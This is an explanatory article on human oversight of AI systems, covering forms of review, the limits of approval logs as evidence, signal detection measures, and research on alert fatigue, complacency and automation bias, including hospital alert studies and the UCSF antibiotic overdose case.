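# Alert fatigue, complacency and paper compliance in human oversight of AI systems

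## What human review of AI is for, and why a record cannot prove it happened

Human review of AI means having a person, the reviewer, check what an AI system recommends or does, with some power to stop or change it. A radiologist looks again at a scan that software has marked as suspicious, a loan officer confirms or rejects a computed credit decision, and a programmer decides whether AI-written code may go into a product. Several laws require such review for high-risk systems, and companies also use it in many cases where the law does not require it. A well-known weakness is that reviewers can receive so many requests that they answer them mechanically, while still producing an orderly record of clicks, signatures and log entries.

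In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human review, which law and research usually call "oversight". One hope is that people judge unusual cases better than a system does, or apply social norms that it lacks. According to the same paper, critics find it ironic that organisations often adopt an AI system because it is meant to outperform human experts, and then ask human experts to catch its mistakes.

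*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of ambition for human review. The reviewer may be expected to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, or to find faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding goal is for the person and system together to do better than either would alone.

### The forms of review

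Forms of human review differ most in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call the reviewer a gate if the process cannot produce a result without them, and a switch if the process runs by default and they can step in.

An approval prompt is a gate. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, stops before a step such as deleting a file and asks a person to allow or refuse it. Confirming a recommendation is also a gate. For example, a judge sees a score for the risk of reoffending and must still decide on parole. A sign-off is another gate, in the form of a recorded statement by a named person that a review took place and that they accept its result. A company may require one before it releases a product.

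A reviewer who monitors a running system intervenes only when something looks wrong, like the operator in Baum and Laux's example who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. In alert triage, software sends an alert about each possible problem it finds, and the reviewer decides which ones deserve action. Because the software also determines where the reviewer looks, a person may never see a problem that raises no alert. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, adds escalation paths, which specify who must respond to a given trigger and how quickly.

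One person can hold several of these positions. In another of Baum and Laux's examples, the driver of an automated car must confirm a lane change, may override the route, and cannot intervene in emergency braking because it is over before anyone could react. Emergency braking can be controlled only in advance, such as by setting how sensitive the brakes are. Some reviewers read daily logs or do a weekly audit. They can change what the system does later but cannot undo a decision that has already taken effect.

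A gate produces an approval for every case, but a switch produces a record only when the reviewer intervenes. When a switch goes unused, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer looked and found no fault or wasn't paying attention.

All these arrangements assume that a person can keep up. By 2026 that had become doubtful wherever AI agents do much of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents generate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the load on each code reviewer at one software company doubled between January 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that the number of finished changes it merges into its shared code each day grew more than tenfold.

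*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that agents should take over code inspection, because human capacity does not grow with AI output and review becomes a formality as the queue grows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) responds to the same pressure by proposing to limit what a system may do without extra authorisation, automate the routine checks, and keep people for the decisions with greater potential impact. The choice between them depends partly on how good human review is when it takes place, which a count of approvals does not measure.

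### Presence, attention and effectiveness

Presence means the procedure has a place for the reviewer, such as a name on the form, an account with approval rights or a seat at the dashboard. Attention means the reviewer examines the case. Effectiveness means the reviewer would notice a bad case and could change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) observes that many organisations take presence as evidence of real control, and uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently.

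Attention alone does not make a reviewer effective. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions. The reviewer needs causal power, so even an alert person is ineffective if the stop button does not work. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it. They also need self-control, which includes staying attentive. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job. Someone who has to file a report after every override, for example, may decide that a doubtful output is good enough.

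EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes a case where reviewers had little practical authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisors had the formal right to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that right. Some local managers discouraged or forbade its use. An advisor could therefore read a file carefully, see that the category was wrong, and still leave it unchanged.

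Reviewers also need enough time, and how much depends on the question. The EDPS briefing compares checking that a photograph shows a person driving, which is quick, with judging whether the driver is committing an offence, which takes longer.

Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by the reviewer's situation, whereas Gaube and colleagues assess it by the reduction in harm. A reviewer may meet all four of Sterz's conditions throughout a year when nothing goes wrong, yet anyone trying to measure the harm prevented that year has almost no evidence to use.

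### Two reviewers, one log

Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 cases, all of them sound. One reads every case, finds nothing wrong and approves it, while the other approves them all without opening any. Both logs contain 100 approvals and differ only in the reviewer's name.

If every case was sound, an auditor cannot learn from the approvals whether the reviewer read the cases. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. A perfect reader would approve all the sound cases, and so would a person who approves everything without reading, whether there are 100 cases or 10,000.

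The two people differ in what each would have done with a bad case. Baum and Laux similarly argue that a monitor who watches without stepping in does not change that output, but would have intervened if it had been defective. Until a bad case arrives, the reader's attention has no effect that a log of approvals could record.

A bad case can take a while to appear. If 2% of cases are bad, a batch of 100 contains none about 13% of the time. If one case in a thousand is bad, about 90% of such batches contain none. Even a careful reader will miss some bad cases, so one mistaken approval does not prove that nobody read the file. The mistake also looks like any other approval in the log until somebody discovers by other means that the case was bad.

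One objection to the example is that people who read their cases sometimes object to sound ones. A reviewer who did so 5% of the time would approve 100 sound cases in a row only about 0.6% of the time, so a log with no objections could suggest that the reviewer wasn't reading. But reviewers who know this can easily reject a few cases at random. Real logs also include details such as comments and times, which may be weak evidence of attention, since a person can leave a page open and software can draft a comment.

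Manji (2026) explains in *Who Approved This?* that an approval record on GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and review each other's changes, holds an account, a revision of the code, a state and a time. Manji is the technical lead of a three-person engineering team at a London startup, where AI coding agents submitted approvals through the lead's own account. Some approvals passed on a decision Manji had made, while for others Manji had left the decision to an agent. GitHub stored the same kind of entry for both, and Manji kept no separate note, so nobody can now tell them apart or use the record to establish even that a person was present.

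The entries can also lose the conditions attached to an approval. One engineer on the team approved two changes on condition that a further fix went in. GitHub stored two plain approvals, and both changes went ahead without the fix. Manji suggests that a team should state what an approval asserts. For this engineer, an approval meant having checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, which is much less than having read every line.

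### Hits, misses and false alarms

To tell the two reviewers apart, somebody must know which cases are actually bad. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory for this in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Objecting to a bad case is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Objecting to a sound case is a false alarm. Prevalence is the share of cases that are bad, and the detection rate is the share of bad cases that the reviewer catches.

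The table below uses invented numbers. Four reviewers each receive the same 1,000 cases, of which 20 are bad, so prevalence is 2%.

| Reviewer | Hits (of 20) | Misses | False alarms (of 980) | All objections | Correct decisions | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, objects readily | 16 | 4 | 49 | 65 | 94.7% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Reads, objects reluctantly | 10 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 98.4% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
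| Reads nothing, objects at random | 1 | 19 | 49 | 50 | 93.2% | 0 | 1.6 |
| Reads nothing, approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | undefined | undefined |

Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell bad cases from sound ones, whatever their readiness to object. The criterion is how much evidence they demand before objecting. One way to picture this is that every case gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Bad cases give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages, and the criterion is the point at which the impression becomes strong enough for an objection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of people who check AI work, gives the standard formulas:

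d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

H is the detection rate and F is the share of sound cases that draw a false alarm. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The reader who objects readily has H = 0.80 and F = 0.05, which convert to 0.84 and −1.64. This gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. A positive c means the reader leans towards approval.

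The formulas give infinite values at rates of exactly 0 or 1, so the last row has no result. A common fix is to add one half to each count, but this can mislead when there are few bad cases. In the last row, it would give a person who read nothing a sensitivity of about 1.3, only because sound cases far outnumber bad ones.

The two readers in the table are equally able to see a problem, but one catches 16 bad cases and the other 10 because their thresholds for objecting differ. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can conceal such a difference. Here accuracy is also misleading, because approving everything unread yields 98% correct decisions, more than the reader who catches the most bad cases achieves. An ordinary log contains only the "all objections" column, where the person who objects at random has more objections than one of the genuine readers.

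A high criterion, meaning that a reviewer objects only on strong evidence, is sometimes right. Someone who objected to every case would catch every bad one and be useless, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that scoring reviewers only on hits rewards suspicion. The best criterion depends on how common bad cases are and on how much harm each kind of error does. With 980 sound cases to 20 bad ones, and misses and false alarms equally harmful, a reviewer should object only to evidence at least 49 times as likely to come from a bad case as from a sound one. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, evidence even slightly more likely to come from a bad case is enough.

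### Four ways attention fails

Inattentive review has several causes, though people often blame it all on tiredness, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Fewer warnings will help a reviewer who gets too many, but not one who has stopped looking because the system never seems to fail.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they become more numerous, more repetitive or less often worth acting on. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who approve one prompt after another until they stop checking them closely.

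Reviewers become complacent when a system rarely fails. After it has worked well for months, they have a sensible reason to turn their attention elsewhere, and they may then check it less than its possible failures warrant.

Automation bias comes from deferring to advice. The reviewer relies on the system's recommendation, or the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence. This can happen even on the first case of the day.

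Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect infrequent events the longer they watch for them. Gaube and colleagues count long passive monitoring among the tasks people are poorly suited to.

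## Alert fatigue: why people stop responding to frequent warnings

Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy or an unusually high dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. The software logs each response, so researchers can study millions of them.

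Doctors override most of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that found override rates between 49% and 96%. For drug allergy alerts alone, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reports an override rate of 81% across about 158,000 alerts at a teaching hospital and 36 primary care practices. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, still reports override rates that can exceed 90%.

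An override can be a sound decision, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against equating overrides with fatigue. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, users overrode an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 742 times out of 1,243. In 661 of those overrides, they picked a reason that named a next step, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart.

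Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. That definition can't be used to test whether more alerts cause more fatigue, because it treats the two as the same thing. Ray and colleagues suggest looking instead for a lasting drop in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

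Two of the three main explanations for such a fall in responses are cognitive overload and desensitization. In cognitive overload, alerts arrive faster than a person can sort the useful ones from the useless. If this is the cause, the same person should respond better when fewer alerts compete for attention. In desensitization, an alert loses its effect through repetition, even when people have plenty of time, much as they stop hearing a ticking clock. If this is the cause, responses to a new alert should start high and then fall, and changing the alert's colour or layout should raise them again.

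A person may also have learned that the alerts are usually wrong, which Ray and colleagues call distrust. The response rate should then rise and fall with the share of alerts that are real, and neither rest nor a new layout would help for long. All three can affect the same person on the same day.

### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

People can have good reason to distrust alerts even when the detector is good. Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector catches 95% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it raises 9.5 real alerts and 499.5 false ones (5% of 9,990), so about one alert in 54 is real.

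It is easy to misread the 5% as the share of alerts that are false. It is the share of safe actions that set off an alert, and there are 999 safe actions for every dangerous one. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

Here p is prevalence, H is the detector's detection rate and F is the share of safe actions it flags. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers.

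| Detector and workload | Real alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 | 1.9% |
| Catches every dangerous action | 10 | 499.5 | 509.5 | 2.0% |
| Flags 0.5% of safe actions | 9.5 | 50 | 59.5 | 16% |
| Flags 0.1% of safe actions | 9.5 | 10 | 19.5 | 49% |
| Original detector, 100 dangerous actions | 95 | 495 | 590 | 16% |

Perfect detection hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. A tenfold cut in the false alarm rate raises that share to about one in six and reduces the number of alerts from 509 to 59 or 60. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would need two hours instead of 17.

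A tenfold cut with no loss of detection requires a better detector, though. If the designers only raise the existing detector's threshold, it will miss more dangerous actions. On the bell-curve model behind d′, lowering F from 5% to 0.5% at the same sensitivity would reduce detection from 95% to about 76%, so the detector would catch 7.6 dangerous actions on average instead of 9.5. The higher threshold could still be safer if the reviewer acts on a large enough share of the real alerts. A reviewer who acts on 60% of the real alerts in the large pile stops 5.7 dangerous actions, and would need to act on 75% of those in the small pile to stop as many.

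Someone who dismisses all 509 alerts unread is right 98% of the time. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much harm a missed dangerous action would do. At two minutes per alert, finding one dangerous action takes about 107 minutes. Few people would spend that long to prevent a misnamed file, but it is well worth the time to prevent the deletion of a customer database.

### What clinicians did with 1.6 million alerts

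Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue, overload and desensitization, using records from 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1% and could hardly fall further, so the clearest results concern the reminders.

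Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same reminder about the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. These are relative falls, so a 30% drop takes an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%.

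Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted reminders at about the same rate as their colleagues, with no detectable difference. However, Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions, and a yearly total of visits is a poor measure of how rushed someone was when a particular reminder appeared.

Part of the 30% drop may arise because clinicians act on a fixed number of reminders per visit, however many they receive. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit, one more reminder would reduce the share such a clinician accepts by 24%, even if they stayed just as attentive. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, so we cannot tell from their result how much of the drop reflects a real loss of attention.

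*A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert that appeared 4.92 times per patient after a redesign, up from 1.12. Users clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after, so clicks per alert fell from about 60% to 14%. The lower rate does not by itself show that users had stopped paying attention. The redesign also changed the alert's format, so the case cannot isolate the effect of volume.

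There is better evidence that people remember messages less well when they receive more of them. Ancker and colleagues describe a trial of public health messages sent to health workers, in which each extra message per week lowered the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%.

In the same records, clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% among those who had first accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A clinician who has already judged an interaction harmless for a patient has some reason to dismiss a repeat warning, but the patient's condition may have changed so that the earlier judgement no longer holds.

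Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, even after allowing for how ill the patients were. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or rely more on the software because they have had less training in pharmacology. Either way, people with different training respond differently to the same system, so a hospital cannot judge the quality of its alerts from the override rate alone.

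### Do responses fade with time?

Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitization by tracking 46 clinicians' acceptance of six new reminders. Acceptance peaked at the start and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

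Six reminders is a small sample. The median clinician was also already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new kind may have seemed familiar from its first day. If so, clinicians were already desensitized before the researchers began measuring their responses.

Responses faded over time in a study by Embi and Leonard (2012), *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*. For 36 weeks, 178 physicians received alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate began at about 50%, fell by 2.7% per period and was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Ancker and colleagues give the period as one week, but Health Data Management's *Study* and Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* report two weeks. Two weeks fits the final response rate better, since eighteen successive falls of 2.7% would reduce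 50% to about 31%, while thirty-six would reduce it to 19%.

According to Health Data Management, physicians were still answering the alert, but referrals to the trial fell from 33% to 9%, much further than responses did. Fatigue may not be the cause, because after some months physicians may already have referred the patients who were suitable and willing.

At a large hospital in Seoul, the override rate began to climb later, after month 12 of an 18-month study. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analysed 2.7 million alerts to 993 doctors. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the order and did not interrupt the doctors, who overrode 62% of them. The override rate averaged about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. But the hospital's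 software also began to produce more alerts at about the time the rate started to rise, so Cha and colleagues could not separate the effect of long exposure from that of volume.

Override rates have risen slowly over longer periods in several places. Légat and colleagues cite two academic medical centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83% in 2004 to 88% in 2013. Gradual desensitization would produce such a rise, but so would the rules added to the software and the entries added to patients' allergy lists over those nine years.

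Ancker and colleagues mention an influential review that found no link across studies between the number of alerts and how often people override them, and a later study with the same result. Comparisons between hospitals don't separate the number of alerts from their quality, so a hospital with few alerts, most of them useless, can have the same override rate as one with many. Ray and colleagues propose a more informative comparison, between types of alert. If people override every type at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible cause. Large differences suggest that people are still telling the alerts apart, perhaps badly, in which case showing severity more clearly may help more than reducing the number of alerts.

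Hospital studies provide stronger evidence that repeated and competing alerts reduce responses than that responses decline steadily after an alert is introduced. The evidence on false alarms is also weaker, because researchers seldom know which alerts in a large dataset were correct.

### Experiments with false alarms and security warnings

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students answered alarms roughly in proportion to how often the alarms were true. This is a mild form of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn from false alarms to ignore true ones.

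Ancker and colleagues think clinicians may behave in the same way. Responding to alarms in proportion to how often they are true is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. In the earlier example, a reviewer who picked 2% of the 509 alerts at random would check about ten of them, and would find a dangerous action in only about one batch out of six. It would be better to check every alert if missing a dangerous action would do enough harm, and none otherwise.

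False alarms may do wider damage than missed problems. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), people performed a tracking task while an automated aid monitored for system failures. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. The false alarms made people less ready to act on a warning and less ready to trust the aid when it was silent.

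Frequent false warnings do not always make people ignore true ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied American air traffic controllers, whose software warns them when two aircraft may come too close. Nearly half the warnings were false, yet controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore a true one. Controllers follow the aircraft on their own displays and often act before the warning sounds, so they have other evidence of whether it is right. A doctor who gets one line of text about a drug interaction may have much less evidence.

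Studies of computer security warnings give the best support for desensitization. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements while people viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repeated viewing and recovered only partly between days. Warnings that varied in appearance held attention better. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the access each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

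People ignore some security warnings more often than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a faulty secure connection, which often appear on harmless sites with a configuration error, but only about a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. Differences in design may explain part of the gap, but so may users' experience of which warnings tend to matter.

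Similar problems affect security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for intrusions. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed analysts on these teams for *99% False Positives*. Many of the alerts the analysts dismissed were technically correct, since the software had detected the behaviour it was designed to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation within the organisation. Similarly, an allergy alert for a drug that the patient has taken safely for years is consistent with the record but gives the doctor nothing to act on.

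### The overdose at UCSF

Few studies measure how much harm alert fatigue causes, according to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The primer cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to unheeded alarms from patient monitors. In the best-known single case, which involved drug alerts, a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a teenage patient about 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic in 2013. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructs the case in *The Digital Doctor*.

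According to *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), the error began when a pharmacist asked the resident physician to change an order to 160 milligrams, which is one pill. The physician typed 160, but the form had kept the unit from the previous order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software therefore multiplied 160 by the boy's weight and calculated a dose of 38.5 pills.

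The software then showed the physician an overdose alert, and the physician clicked out of it. AHRQ reports that colleagues had advised the physician to ignore the alerts. The pharmacist who received the order also got an alert and clicked out of it. Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* attributes this to the number of alerts, which was 30,000 a month for UCSF's doctors and 160,000 for its pharmacists. Seegert's *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) adds that the system did not distinguish serious errors from minor inaccuracies. The alert for a 38-fold overdose therefore did not stand out from the alerts for trivial discrepancies that staff dismissed every day.

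The Hospitalist says instead that everyone kept the dose because they trusted the electronic record. Trust in the software cannot by itself explain the first two dismissals, since the alerts came from the same software as the dose, and someone who trusted both equally would have had a reason to stop. The physician and the pharmacist relied on the order but disregarded the warning about it, as one would expect of people who had learned that orders are usually right and alerts are usually wrong.

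A robot, not a person, counted out the pills in the order and sealed them in barcoded packets, which went to a nurse who was covering an unfamiliar ward. The nurse doubted the number of pills, but scanning the barcodes confirmed that it matched the order. The scan could detect the wrong drug or the wrong patient but not a wrong order, because it checked the pills against the order itself. The robot had worked from the same order, so its packets gave the nurse no independent evidence that the dose was right.

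The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). He survived. Wachter says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that the hospital had the best computer system money could buy, so the same error could happen anywhere.

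## Complacency and automation bias: why people stop checking reliable systems

People also stop checking systems that are nearly always right, even when alerts are few and they have plenty of time to check. Complacency concerns how much a person checks such a system, while automation bias concerns how they respond to its answer or to the lack of one.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it. The nurse at UCSF made a commission error by giving the overdose after the barcodes matched the order.

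Complacency mostly produces omissions, because the person isn't looking when the system fails. A missed tumour can therefore come from either complacency or automation bias. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey trace both to attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to handle well. Some people then never look at the evidence behind the machine's answer, while others look too inattentively to notice that it contradicts the answer. Requiring people to look at the evidence would help only the first group. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from earlier experiments that experts are susceptible as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably fix the problem.

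### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, including monitoring the automation. The operator must then check a machine that is meant to do the job better than they can. Critics see the same irony in human review of AI. If the machine also uses more factors and works faster than a person can, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

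Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The usual solution is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not monitor it well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

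Long periods of monitoring also make operators worse at taking over. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way and is probably facing an unusual fault. The automatic controls may also have compensated for the fault, so that nobody noticed it until it was beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

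### Steady and changing reliability in a flight simulator

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In the experiment, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

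For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than participants with the changing one.

Some people in the constant group had an automation routine that was consistently poor, so the comparison is between steady and changing reliability rather than between good and bad automation. One explanation is that people settle on a level of checking once a system becomes predictable, and reconsider it when the system's performance changes. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers some support for an explanation based on learning. Its computer simulation of human performance, built from networks of simple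 linked units, reproduced both the basic complacency effect and the effect of changing reliability, so carelessness may not be needed to explain the results.

When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This need not contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because Bainbridge was writing about displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas the simulator produced enough malfunctions for the researchers to compare detection within half-hour sessions. The complacency finding applies most directly to reviewers who have other work to do, such as a programmer who supervises an AI agent while writing something else.

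### When checking less is sensible

If a system rarely fails, it can be sensible to check it less and spend the time elsewhere. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, made this argument against the idea of complacency. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, also object that using the word blames operators for missing signals when the fault may lie in poor system design.

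Suppose a check takes one minute and catches every failure, while a missed failure leads to 200 minutes of repair work. Checking then saves time overall only if the system fails more than once in 200 cases. If the system fails once in 1,000 cases, each check takes a minute and saves an average of 12 seconds of repair work. A reviewer who never checks this system will miss every failure but lose less time overall than one who checks every case. If a missed failure leads to 10,000 minutes of repair work instead, each check saves an average of ten minutes, and the reviewer should check every case.

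Even a reviewer who checks at the ideal rate will miss some failures. Someone who glances at a display every 20 seconds has a one in four chance of seeing a warning that lasts five seconds. According to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, researchers who want to show that people are complacent must therefore show that those people looked less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to define.

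*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to define the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model rates how efficient each way of dividing attention is. When the researchers applied it to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently but improved over time. Complacency should have made them less efficient as they gained experience of a reliable system, so the researchers rejected it as the explanation for the poor monitoring. The model also counts against a simple version of Moray's objection, because the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was.

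To separate complacency from a sensible use of attention, researchers would need to record where people look and work out beforehand the best rate of checking. They could then raise the penalty for missing a failure or make failures more common. People who allocate attention sensibly should check more in response, while people who follow a habit may not. Removing the other tasks is less informative because both groups might check more when they have nothing else to do, so the improvement that Parasuraman and colleagues saw when monitoring was the only task does not settle the dispute.

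Experience can also make a system seem safer than it is. A system that fails on average once in 100 cases has about a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without a failure, and a reviewer who saw those 300 might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it hardly ever fails. A long record of good performance is also weak evidence about a system that has since changed.

Missed errors may also harm someone other than the reviewer. A reviewer with a quota loses time by checking, while a patient or customer suffers if the reviewer misses an error. A rate of checking that makes sense for the reviewer can then be much too low for everyone else. Telling the reviewer to be more careful would not change that incentive.

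### Physicians and an AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system that people trust becomes unreliable. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system also classified every recording. The researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had actually set its answers by hand. Its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

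The recordings came with moving pictures of the sound. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers expected the second procedure to help people catch the AI's errors, because they would already have formed a view.

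Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than unaided people, judging by the answers the second group gave before seeing the advice. Those unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the session, so tiredness is an unlikely cause of the decline.

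Judging first brought no benefit. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. People who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first and 50% expected from guessing. This isn't enough to conclude that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it.

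After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

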